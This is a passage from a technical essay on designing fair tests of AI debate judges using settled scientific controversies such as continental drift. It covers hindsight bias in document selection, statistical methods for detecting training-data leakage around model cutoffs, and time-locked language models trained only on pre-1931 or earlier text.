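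Comparing several judges on one list makes this worse. Paleka and colleagues describe a series of coin flips in which a hidden fair coin first decides whether the flips will favour heads or tails by two to one. Half the time the flips will favour heads, and a forecaster who always bets on heads will then probably beat an honest forecaster who says 50%. The share of vindicated dissenters on a list of controversies has a similar effect, because the best-scoring judge may be the one whose general attitude to experts happens to suit the list. Testing the judges on several lists from different fields and periods would make such luck less likely.

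In Zhang and Stadie's model, leakage can be greatest when an outcome is both surprising and well documented. A judge with only a slight memory of each case could therefore gain a great deal from leakage on a list of famous upsets, but almost nothing on a list of obscure disputes that the experts got right.

### Which papers reach the file

Document selection starts long before the test, when a library decides whether to keep a geologist's papers and someone decides whether they are worth scanning. Both steps may favour the side that won the controversy, though this is a conjecture. The studies of search engines show that later fame affects which old documents are easy to find, but they don't measure which ones survive.

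For continental drift, the bias could even favor the losing side. Schuchert was a professor at Yale and Willis at Stanford, wealthy universities that could preserve their work whatever became of their views. Later fame might matter more for scanning and translation than for survival. A historian could test this by matching scientists who were equally prominent before a dispute ended and comparing how much of their work is available online today.

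A designer's choice of documents can favour the side that later proved right. Wegener's case for continental drift included measurements of longitude that seemed to show Greenland moving west by many metres a year. The measurements were wrong, since the real movement is a few centimetres a year at most. A designer who wants a concise file may leave them out and keep the matching fossils and rocks, which still look like good evidence. Wegener's opponents then lose the chance to attack one of the weakest parts of his case, and the judge sees a better argument for drift than anyone made in 1926.

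The wording of the question can also reveal the outcome. Asking whether the continents have moved thousands of kilometres tests only the part of Wegener's theory that was later accepted. A geologist in 1926 might instead have asked whether the continents push through the ocean floor, which they don't. A tester who uses only the first question makes a partly right theory look entirely right.

### Histories written from the winning side

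Historians discussed this problem long before language models existed. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticised historians who studied the past with reference to the present and divided people into those who helped progress and those who obstructed it. His main examples came from English politics and religion, but historians of science later adopted the term "whig history" for accounts that judge old theories by modern ones. Butterfield thought the fault grew worse as a history became shorter, because the writer has to decide what to leave out and can easily do so by present-day standards. His argument would apply strongly to a one-page case file.

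Thomas Kuhn made a related argument about science textbooks in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He wrote that after a major change of theory, scientists rewrite their textbooks and mention mainly the earlier work that seems to lead to the new theory. Earlier scientists then appear to have been working on today's problems. If Kuhn is right, a designer who learned geology from textbooks may choose the wrong documents even when trying to be fair, because the textbooks have shaped the designer's idea of what the dispute was about. For example, American geologists in the 1920s were also arguing about how their science should proceed, which a designer could easily mistake for a side issue.

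In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist of science David Bloor argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. On this view, they shouldn't explain one group's acceptance of a theory by the evidence and another's rejection of it by prejudice. A case file breaks this rule if it says that Wegener "noticed" the fit of the coasts while Americans "were attached to" permanent continents. Both statements might be accurate, but a judge can tell from them which side the writer thinks was right. To follow Bloor's rule, the writer could give both sides' evidence or describe both sides' training and loyalties.

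The philosopher Larry Laudan objected to Bloor's proposal. He argued that having good reasons for a belief can be part of what explains it, so sociologists shouldn't treat rational and irrational beliefs alike. A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the writer of a case file can use the same kinds of explanation for both sides without claiming that their reasons were equally good, which is for the judge to decide.

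A practical reply to all three writers is that some hindsight is unavoidable. A test can score verdicts only on settled questions, and nobody in 1926 could have said which of geology's open questions would be settled by 2026. David Hull, another philosopher, argued in 1979 that historians need present knowledge to reconstruct the past and make it intelligible to modern readers.

The reply is right about scoring, but it doesn't justify using hindsight to choose the arguments. A tester can draw up the list of questions first and then find out which were settled, and can keep the outcomes from whoever assembles the documents.

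### Choosing without the outcome

The best starting point is a list of open questions from the time, such as David Hilbert's 23 unsolved mathematical problems, published in 1900. His tenth problem asked for a general procedure to decide whether equations of a certain kind have whole-number solutions. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no such procedure exists, but Hilbert didn't choose the problem with that answer in mind. For disputes with two clear sides, a tester could draw cases at random from review articles or the programmes of scientific meetings.

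Even then, discarding the unsettled questions can bring back the bias. Suppose an old list contains 100 claims by dissenters, of which 20 are true, and that researchers eventually settle 80% of the true claims, because discoveries attract attention, but only 30% of the false ones, because people lose interest in them. That leaves 16 true claims and 24 false ones, so dissenters are right in 40% of the settled cases but only 20% of all cases. Testers should therefore report how many questions they discarded. If they discarded many, the remaining cases may be a poor guide to open questions.

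A list of cases should also include disputes in which the dissenter was wrong. The Australian geologist S. Warren Carey defended continental drift in the 1950s, when many geologists still rejected it, and was largely right. He also argued that the Earth was expanding, an idea geologists rejected then and still reject. A judge who always sides with the dissenter would get the first dispute right and the second wrong.

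The tester could choose equal numbers of vindicated and failed dissenters, but that would hide how often experts are right, which a judge can reasonably take into account. The tester could instead keep the sample as drawn and report accuracy separately for the two groups. A judge that always backs the dissenter would score 100% on the vindicated group and 0% on the failed group, so the average of the two scores would be 50% regardless of the groups' sizes.

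Disputes that remain open are also useful, even though the tester can't mark the verdicts. If judges know that the test includes some, they can no longer infer that the answer must be one that people could have confirmed by now. The tester can also watch for judges who back the dissenter with great confidence in these disputes. Since specialists still can't settle them, such a judge is probably following a rule or too easily persuaded.

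The tester should write a rule for selecting documents before drawing any cases, and apply it to every case. The rule might take every paper on the question from a fixed set of journals over the ten years before the as-of date, and allow each side the same number of words. If that produces too much text, the rule could keep only the papers cited most often before that date, so that later fame has no influence. It would probably include Wegener's measurements of Greenland if his contemporaries took them seriously.

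A tester who needs a search engine can use one that only counts matching words, or a search model trained before the as-of date. Paleka and colleagues suggest these options and accept that the results may be much worse.

A person or program still has to check the documents for later information, and what the checker knows matters. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), the model that screens web pages sees the question and the correct answer. This helps the model recognise subtle hints, but it might also remove a page that really is old because the page supports the right answer too well. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a reviewer that sees neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether a page contains information from after the as-of date. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, including those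 whose timing stayed unclear. When the same reviewer re-examined 3,087 pages with more reasoning effort, it made the same decision for 95.7% of them. This shows that the reviewer is consistent, but its decisions could still be wrong.

The reviewer who doesn't know the answer is the better model for a debate test, because that reviewer can't use the outcome to favour one side's documents. But withholding whole pages can still favour one side by accident. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original version of an updated article may have contained evidence against what later happened. A forecaster at the time would have read that evidence and perhaps been misled, so removing the page makes forecasting look easier than it was. If the reviewer withholds a reprint of Schuchert's objections because of a modern editor's note, the judge loses part of the case against drift. Before accepting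 that gap, the tester should look for a copy from the period without the note.

If a dispute is still open, a tester can save the documents before anyone knows the outcome, as Tao and colleagues did, but may have to wait decades for the dispute to be settled. Tao and colleagues' questions were settled within about two weeks, while geologists took about half a century to accept that the continents move.

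## Measuring leakage around a training cutoff

Even if the case file is clean and the documents are a fair selection, a judge model may still remember how a controversy ended. Its scores on old questions can't show how much that memory helps. But a model can't remember an outcome from after its training cutoff, so forecasting researchers often use the cutoff as a natural experiment. They ask one model about events from before and after that date, and suspect leakage if it does much better on the earlier ones.

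### Scores before and after

In tests of simulated ignorance, Li and colleagues found that forecasts got sharply worse at each model's training cutoff. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at January 2025. If later questions were simply harder, both models should have got worse at the same date.

Trading profits fall similarly after the cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 shares in the middle two quarters of 2021 and the last two quarters of 2024. The market rose by 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios (the return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of returns) were 51% to 62% lower in the second.

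That comparison is weaker than it looks, because similar market returns don't make two periods equally easy to trade, and no model with a cutoff before 2021 traded in both as a control. Safe investments also paid almost nothing in 2021 and roughly 5% a year in late 2024. If the Sharpe ratios used actual interest rates, the return above the safe rate from just holding the market would have fallen by about a fifth, even without leakage.

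Other researchers found hardly any change at the cutoff. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on questions from prediction markets, the Brier scores before and after the cutoff differ by less than 0.03 for every Claude model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better after its cutoff (0.186) than before it (0.196). But the results differed between prominent and obscure events. Before the cutoff, the Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded questions as on lightly traded ones, and after it they did worse on the heavily traded ones. This fits the idea that models mostly remember outcomes that received a lot of coverage. If so, leakage is a problem for a test that uses continental drift, because the outcome of that controversy has been widely covered.

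### Things nobody could have predicted

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for knowledge that nobody could have had at the time, so they didn't have to rely on a comparison across the cutoff. They gave Meta's Llama 2 70B the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. Even when instructed to consider only information up to the call, the model mentioned "COVID-19", a name that didn't yet exist, in 6.8% of its answers, compared with 12.2% without the instruction.

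Some of the leakage was less obvious. The model mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak in 8.0% of its answers about 2020, compared with 2.2% when it predicted risks for 2019 from calls a year earlier. One such answer doesn't prove leakage, because a company could reasonably have worried about an outbreak in 2019, but the increase is suspicious.

Sarkar and Vafa's other test used elections to the US House of Representatives. They gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races from 2014 to 2022 and asked it to pick the likelier winner. In races with a margin of 0.5% to 2%, which researchers usually treat as unpredictable, it picked correctly 70% to 80% of the time. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American politics. If some dated from after the election, part of the leak may have come from the prompt instead of the training data.

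To see why unpredictable events are useful, split an outcome into two parts:

outcome = best forecast from past information + surprise

A forecast that uses only past information can't be correlated with the part of the outcome that this information couldn't predict. The outcome of a very close election is almost impossible to predict beforehand, so a model that reliably picks the winner must be using later information. Sarkar and Vafa point out that a positive result on this test shows leakage, but a negative one doesn't rule it out.

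This approach would work for a debate set in 1926, because it doesn't depend on how long ago the dispute ended. A tester could ask the judge to predict the magnetic pattern of the Atlantic floor. A judge that describes mirrored stripes is using later knowledge. However, the answer wouldn't show how much that knowledge affects the verdict on continental drift.

### A gap without leakage

Zhang and Stadie found that models can do better on older questions without having read any of the answers. They used ForecastBench, a forecasting test that keeps adding new questions, and gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. To allow for differences in difficulty, they compared each model with the crowd forecast from before the outcome:

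score = crowd's squared error − model's squared error

They then split each model's questions at the median date. No model could have memorised any of the outcomes, so a sound check should have found no leakage. But GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, and only MiniMax-M3 did not.

The likely explanation is recency. Training data that end in December can include the state of a war or an election campaign that month, which helps a model more with a question that resolves in February than with one that resolves in July. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same few months of 2026, none of the gaps was significant, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The original gaps had depended on the length of the period the questions covered. MiniMax-M3 had passed because it had the latest cutoff and therefore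 the shortest period.

This weakens comparisons between distant periods, such as the trading-agent comparison. The sharp changes that Li and colleagues found are better evidence because the effect of recency should fade gradually, but recency could still explain part of each change if the averages cover many months.

Conversely, if the newer questions are easier, they can hide leakage on the older ones, so the flat scores of the Claude models don't prove that their backtests are free of leakage. The wording of the questions matters too. Zhang and Stadie cite an experiment in which models that had been exposed to the material showed no decline after the cutoff on questions that a language model had written or reworded.

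### Looking for a jump

Zhang and Stadie propose three ways to separate leakage from recency. The simplest uses only questions that resolved close to the cutoff. Economists call this method regression discontinuity, and its estimate is

jump = loss just after the cutoff − loss just before it

If a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.21 on those that resolved just after, the jump is 0.06. The method assumes that performance without leakage would change smoothly over time. Apart from the outcomes themselves, the training data helps almost as much with questions from the week after the cutoff as with those from the week before, so only memorised outcomes should cause a sudden change.

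The jump at the cutoff can understate leakage because developers may not yet have collected much text about the last outcomes before the cutoff, and because some outcomes just after it were already obvious, like an election with decisive polls. The jump can also overstate leakage if leaked outcomes make the model worse at later questions, for example by teaching it that most events don't happen.

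Even a perfect estimate applies only at the cutoff. To correct the scores on older questions, the tester has to extend the trend from after the cutoff backwards and guess how the model would have performed without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with coding problems, the estimated leakage for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points, depending on the curve they fitted and the period they used.

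### Comparing with a clean model

A second model can show how much of the change is recency. The control's cutoff must come before all the questions, so that it can't have memorised any of the outcomes. The estimate, known as difference-in-differences, is

inflation = (target's loss after − target's loss before) − (control's loss after − control's loss before)

"Before" and "after" refer to the target's cutoff. Suppose the target's loss rises from 0.12 to 0.20 and the control's from 0.21 to 0.24. The control's rise of 0.03 is the recency effect. Subtracting it from the target's rise of 0.08 leaves 0.05 for leakage. The target's corrected loss on the older questions is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17.

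The control doesn't have to be as good as the target, because constant differences in ability cancel. But its performance without leakage must change over time by the same amount as the target's, which is hard to guarantee. A weak control may forecast too poorly to benefit from recent knowledge, so its scores stay flat and the calculation counts the target's benefit from that knowledge as leakage. If the control's performance declines more over time than the target's, the calculation underestimates leakage. Zhang and Stadie check for both problems by comparing the two models' trends on questions that neither could have memorised.

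### Asking in different words

The remaining method needs neither a cutoff nor a control. The tester asks each old question in several paraphrases, averages the forecasts, and checks whether they are correlated with the errors. In the convex-pull model, where w is the fraction of the way that leakage moves a forecast towards the truth,

covariance(forecast, outcome − forecast) = w(1 − w) × average of c(1 − c)

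where c is the crowd's forecast. Take two questions on which an honest forecast is 50%, one about an event that happened and one about an event that didn't. With w = 0.5, the forecasts become 75% and 25%. The higher one is still 25 points too low and the lower one 25 points too high, so forecasts and errors move together, with a covariance of 0.0625. Without leakage, both forecasts stay at 50% and the covariance is zero.

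The covariance is also zero when w = 1, because the forecasts are then 100% and 0% and there are no errors to correlate. The paraphrase test therefore can't detect complete memorisation. It can't measure partial memorisation either, because the covariance rises and then falls as w increases.

The formula also assumes that w is the same for every question and that the honest forecasts are well calibrated and match the crowd's. Real models are often overconfident, which makes the covariance negative and can hide leakage, so the tester first has to recalibrate the forecasts using questions that the model can't have memorised. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on Qwen3.5 with eight paraphrases per question, one standard recalibration method gave a covariance clearly above zero and another didn't. They had decided beforehand that the two methods had to agree, so they didn't count the result as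 a detection.

### Planted leakage

Researchers can check these methods by training twin models in which they control the leak. Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model on about 95 million tokens (short pieces of text). Both models were trained on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents for one model stated the outcomes, while the researchers removed the outcomes from the other model's documents. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents.

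The model that read the outcomes had no advantage on questions with no documents (−0.003). A single document improved its Brier score by about 0.01, 16 copies of the document by about 0.04, and 64 copies by 0.063. With 64 copies, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

Recency did not cause a false positive. The copy without outcomes had learned useful background, since it beat the original model by 0.036 on the questions it had read about. It still showed no significant jump at the simulated cutoff, while the copy with outcomes showed a jump of 0.052.

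However, the true average benefit to the questions with planted documents was only 0.024, less than half the jump. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The model learned to favour "no", which hurt its forecasts on later questions, where "yes" was more common. The clean copy's non-significant jump of 0.012 accounted for another part. A jump may therefore show that leakage exists while giving a poor estimate of its size.

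The paraphrase test performed poorly without corrections. Its covariance was negative for both the copy with planted documents and the clean copy without them. It became positive where it should have been only after the researchers recalibrated the forecasts and subtracted the clean copy's result. They could make these corrections only because they had a clean copy.

The experiment involved further training of a single model, and the highest average w was 0.42, so it doesn't cover an outcome as familiar as plate tectonics. Heavier repetition has been studied in Hubble, a set of models that other researchers trained from scratch with test questions and answers in the data. Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and 256 copies raised it by about 40.

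### Results for leading models

On existing models, Zhang and Stadie found much less leakage than the simple comparison suggests. For five of them, they compared questions from before and after July 2025 and used GPT-5 as the control. A positive number means that the model did better on the older questions:

| Model | Simple gap | Gap after comparison with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 |
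| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly positive. Replacing GPT-5 as the control with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised Qwen's adjusted gap from 0.020 to 0.055, as expected from too weak a control.

These results don't rule out leakage. Qwen's cutoff is some time in 2026, so it may have memorised outcomes on both sides of July 2025, and equal leakage on both sides would cancel out in the comparison. If DeepSeek-V3.2's data end by January 2025, as Li and colleagues state, it can have memorised hardly any of the outcomes on either side. The comparisons could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, so all five could have missed an effect the size of the planted leakage, which averaged 0.024.

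A search for jumps at the documented cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also found nothing significant. But a more sensitive comparison found a significant drop for GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie compared it with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known, and which therefore could not contain leakage. Relative to those forecasts, GPT-5.5's score fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124. That estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. There were also apparent jumps of up to 0.048 at some dates without a cutoff, but all were below the interval.

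The method worked as expected on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems for which earlier work had documented contamination. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its own. Neither fell significantly at other models' cutoffs. Claude's result became marginal after an adjustment for problem difficulty.

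### Recall probes and membership tests

Another approach is to ask a model what it remembers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure of recall is

recall = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

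The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to Kodak's shares rising on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent them up by about 318%. Average recall was well above zero for the years before the model's December 2023 cutoff and fell almost to zero immediately after it.

A model may remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. Gao and colleagues tested for use by checking whether the model's forecasts from news headlines predicted returns better when recall was high. An increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the relationship between forecasts and returns by about 32%. The effect was absent in 2024, after the cutoff, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because recall was then close to zero everywhere, which left little variation to test. Companies that get a lot of coverage might also be easier to forecast for legitimate reasons.

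A model can answer confidently without remembering the outcome. When Jia ran a similar probe, asking each question 20 times, three small Llama models gave the correct market direction only 43% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B was right 68% of the time. A tester should therefore check what a judge claims to remember against real outcomes before relying on it.

A tester could probe recall of old disputes by giving the judge the names of two opponents and a date, then asking who turned out to be right, with "unknown" as an option. This would help sort obscure disputes into those the judge recalls and those it may not. For continental drift, the tester already knows that the judge recalls the outcome, so the probe would only confirm it.

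Membership tests check only whether a particular text was in the training data. Many of them rely on how well the model predicts the text. According to a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues that Zhang and Stadie cite, such tests do little better than chance on large language models. Tests that appeared to work were picking up differences in date between the texts inside and outside the training data. Even a perfect membership test would be of little use here. A judge can learn from thousands of books and web pages that the continents move, so ruling out one textbook doesn't show that the judge doesn't know they move.

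### When training data really end

Every method that uses a training cutoff depends on the correct date, and the official date can be misleading. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes a study, *Dated Data*, that tested models on successive versions of the same documents. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. A rise in perplexity for newer versions suggests that the model's knowledge of the subject ends around where the rise begins. This point was often well before the stated cutoff, because recent copies of the web contain many old pages and developers who remove near-duplicates may keep an older version.

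Jia found that models' recall of market outcomes stopped up to eight months before their developers' reported cutoff. The cutoff can also be later than it first appears. Llama 2's main training data stop in September 2022, but its fine-tuning data run to July 2023.

If a model's knowledge of outcomes ends in April but the tester uses a stated cutoff of December, the tester will count questions from April to December as possibly leaked even though the model learned none of their outcomes. There will be no jump in December, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model has no leakage. Trying several cutoff dates helps catch this error. For GPT-5.5, moving the assumed cutoff 30 or 60 days later reduced the jump by about as much as expected if December 2025 was correct.

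Even if most of a model's knowledge ends early, its training data may still leak the answers to later questions, since a single document had a measurable effect in the planted-leakage experiment. The safest choice for a debate test is a dispute that was settled after the latest date on which the developer could have added data or released the model's final weights.

### Controversies settled decades ago

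Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on forecasting questions from 2024 to 2026 and on recent programming problems. Nobody seems to have tried them on long-settled scientific disputes, so what follows is inference.

Geologists accepted continental drift in the 1960s, so an error of a few months in a 2025 cutoff hardly matters. But it also means there is no jump at the cutoff to observe. Every current general-purpose model learned from text written long after the old disputes were settled, so they all fall on the side of its cutoff where leakage occurs.

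A clean control would be a model trained only on text from before the dispute ended, but such a model would be far weaker than today's. If it had a Brier score of 0.30 on a set of old disputes and a modern judge scored 0.05, the difference of 0.25 would combine leakage with better reasoning. To remove the difference in ability, the tester would also need both models to judge comparable disputes from after the modern judge's cutoff, and a model whose knowledge stops in 1926 could hardly judge a dispute about gene editing. A mismatched control can badly distort the estimate. In the coding experiment, Zhang and Stadie used an old version of GPT-4 that couldn't have seen any of the problems and got leakage estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points for GPT-4o, against about 9 with newer controls. They rejected the higher figures because the results of GPT-4o and the old GPT-4 changed too differently over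 time.

The paraphrase test can't detect leakage for plate tectonics because the judge has fully memorised the answer. It might detect faint memories of obscure disputes, but it would need many such disputes and a substitute for the crowd forecast, since there was no prediction market on, for example, continental drift in 1926. It would also need clean questions for recalibration, which would have to come from recent disputes.

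Tests for impossible knowledge and recall probes still work, but they only detect leakage. To measure how much a remembered outcome changes a debate, a tester could give two copies of a judge the same accounts of obscure or invented disputes, but include the outcomes for only one copy. Both copies would then give verdicts on the disputes, without debate and after the same debates. The difference between their verdicts would show the effect of a known amount of leakage in each condition. It wouldn't show how much hindsight an existing judge brings to the 1926 case.

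### Disputes settled after the cutoff

Disputes settled after the models' training cutoff are much better for testing. The judge and debaters can't have memorised the answer, so there is no answer leakage to estimate. If the as-of date is at or after the cutoff, their training data also contain no evidence from after that date. The tester can measure the benefit of debate directly, and can compare slightly older disputes with newer ones to look for a jump in results at the cutoff.

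Suitable cases are scarce, though. ForecastBench supplied 1,646 usable questions over about two years, but most were about whether an event happened. To be usable, a scientific dispute needs two developed positions and then decisive evidence, all within the months since the cutoff. Disputes that end so quickly are probably ones a single measurement could settle, unlike continental drift, where the argument over how to weigh the evidence lasted decades.

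Older models offer a longer period. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data end in September 2021, which leaves about five years of later disputes, but success with such a weak judge may be poor evidence about current ones. Measuring the effect of debate takes many disputes. If debate raised accuracy from 55% to 70%, a tester would need about 160 disputes with a debate and a different 160 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

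## Models trained only on text from before the outcome

Few scientific disputes begin and end after a current model's training cutoff, so a tester may have to use a model with an earlier cutoff. A time-locked model trained only on text from before the dispute ended can't have learned the outcome.

In his talk on vintage language models, Evans proposed models with cutoffs from AD 200 to 2019, mainly for testing methods of forecasting and invention. Researchers could give a model with a 2019 cutoff the first reports of the pandemic and see how well it predicted the next six months, or test whether a model with a 1989 cutoff would invent the web. A debate test requires less of the model, because the tester supplies the possible answers and the debaters supply the arguments.

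The main obstacles are the shortage of old text and the cost of training. Evans thought that a strong model might need 50 trillion words and cost $200 million or more to train. To stretch the old text, he suggested training a weak model on it and having that model write paraphrases for a stronger one, so that no modern model contributes to the data. To save money, developers could train one model on text up to a certain date, copy it, and train only one of the copies on later text. The copies would also help measure leakage, because they are close to what Zhang and Stadie's definition requires: two otherwise identical models, one trained with the bridge data and one without.

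### talkie, TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B

Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters, was the largest time-locked model its developers knew of in April 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to then. To catch misdated documents, they used a program that looks for short word sequences typical of later writing.

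A model trained this way only continues text, so it needs further training to answer questions. The usual data for that training would introduce modern knowledge, so Levine and colleagues made question-and-answer pairs from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers to new prompts and trained talkie to favor the higher-rated ones, which raised its average rating from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The final round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

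The team also trained a modern counterpart on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. It offers both models for controlled comparisons through talkie-lm, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and an earlier cutoff, 1913. The team trained it on 54 billion tokens from 1700 onwards, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. They selected documents by catalogue date, then removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details.

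TypewriterLM's instruction training was stricter than talkie's. Every word of an answer had to come from an old source passage or from a short list of words like "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and people checked them. For a larger set of 287,860 question-answer pairs, the 1913 model was trained to write the questions itself. But modern models ranked or filtered the examples in both sets, so their preferences could still affect what TypewriterLM learned to treat as a good answer.

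Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that both the main training and the fine-tuning use only texts from before each model's cutoff. *History-LLMs Project*, a summary by iamwil, lists 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. If a document has several possible dates, the team uses the latest, and it drops documents whose source gives a doubtful date. It also checks during training that the models learn facts from before the cutoff but not from after it.

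The several cutoffs of the Ranke-4B models would be useful for the continental drift case. None of the models' training text should include the outcome, but the 1946 model's text, unlike the 1913 model's, may include later arguments for and against drift. If the two models were equally able but gave different verdicts on the same debate, the extra 33 years of text would be a likely reason. Comparing them would be a way to study evidence leakage without answer leakage.

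### How later text gets in

The cutoff excludes later text only if the documents are dated correctly. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and traced this to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The catalogue listed the whole series under 1882, the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

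The same mistake could reveal the outcome of the continental drift debate. *Nature* began in 1869, and in 1963 it published the paper that explained the magnetic stripes on the sea floor. A filter that dated every issue of the journal to 1869 would let that paper into the training data.

While collecting 294,369 Polish documents from 1800–1918 for *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) checked the sources of 3,978 of them and removed 13 scans from a lending collection that holds modern editions. The date field had flagged none of these scans. Searching the text for modern words helps, but it misses modern books that don't contain any, and it gives false alarms. For example, "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the Polish press in 1914, and a loan from 1908 was due to run until 1968.

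Translations are a particular problem because a library may classify them by when the author wrote the original. Kocur's corpus included a Polish translation of Proust from the late 1930s. Text that was certainly too late made up 0.04% of the corpus, and the upper limit for that source was 0.38%. The same 0.04% share of talkie's training data would be about 104 million tokens, or some 800 books. In the continental drift case, a 1966 English translation of Wegener's 1929 edition could enter a corpus under the earlier date, along with any preface or notes written for modern readers.

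Old books often contain later notes and prefaces. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to build a Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff from collections that give no publication dates. The first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines, which assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When asked to explain "fire-wheel carriage", an old term for a train, the resulting model answered that it was "what is now called a train".

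Liu then had a modern model classify the books by date and wrote rules to delete late passages. A search of the cleaned corpus for most of the keywords in those rules found no late text, but this showed only that the rules had run. A search for other signs of late text found at least four whole books that seemed to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. Liu published a list of the affected files and added the missing rules to the released programs, but the model Liu tested had already been trained on this material.

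Transcribing old books can also leak later information into the training data. Levine and colleagues found that training on text that conventional software scanned from old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI systems read old print more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts. The team is therefore building its own transcription system for historical text.

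Hindsight can also leak in more subtly, through feedback from modern models. After training with Claude as judge, an earlier version of talkie answered in the numbered lists typical of websites. Levine and colleagues accept that such feedback makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and hope to replace Claude with their own time-locked models. Modern style is a minor fault in a debate judge, but a preference for the kind of reasoning that modern readers find convincing would be worse. Nobody has tested whether the feedback also taught talkie that preference.

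### What tests for leaked knowledge can miss

One test measures a model's surprise at descriptions of historical events, which is higher when the model assigns the words a lower probability. Levine and colleagues tested Talkie on almost 5,000 event descriptions from *The New York Times*. Its surprise rose for events after its cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in TypewriterLM.

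These averages show that the filtering mostly worked, but they can't rule out a few leaked facts. An earlier version of Talkie contained information about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the released version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked models directly about events and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite check the answers. Talkie added something correct to the event's description for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For the TypewriterLM version trained on the larger question set, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6% (about seven of 1,168 later events).

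A low figure is less reassuring when the model recalls little in general. TypewriterLM failed on four-fifths of the earlier events, though its books must have covered many of them. If the test misses leaked knowledge just as often, seven detected events would correspond to about 34 in all, or 3%. This correction is crude, partly because some of the seven may have been lucky guesses.

Liu's experiment shows more directly what such tests can miss, because Liu knew the training data contained late material. Lüshi-1840's surprise, relative to a modern model's, was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But the increase began before 1840, because the court records that make up much of the late text stop in 1820. The search of the corpus had found late books and notes, but none of Liu's tests on the model revealed them.

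Liu also trained small models with the same design on different corpora. Adding later court records reduced the increase in surprise from 33% to 16%. So the test responds to large additions of later text, even though it missed the scattered contamination.

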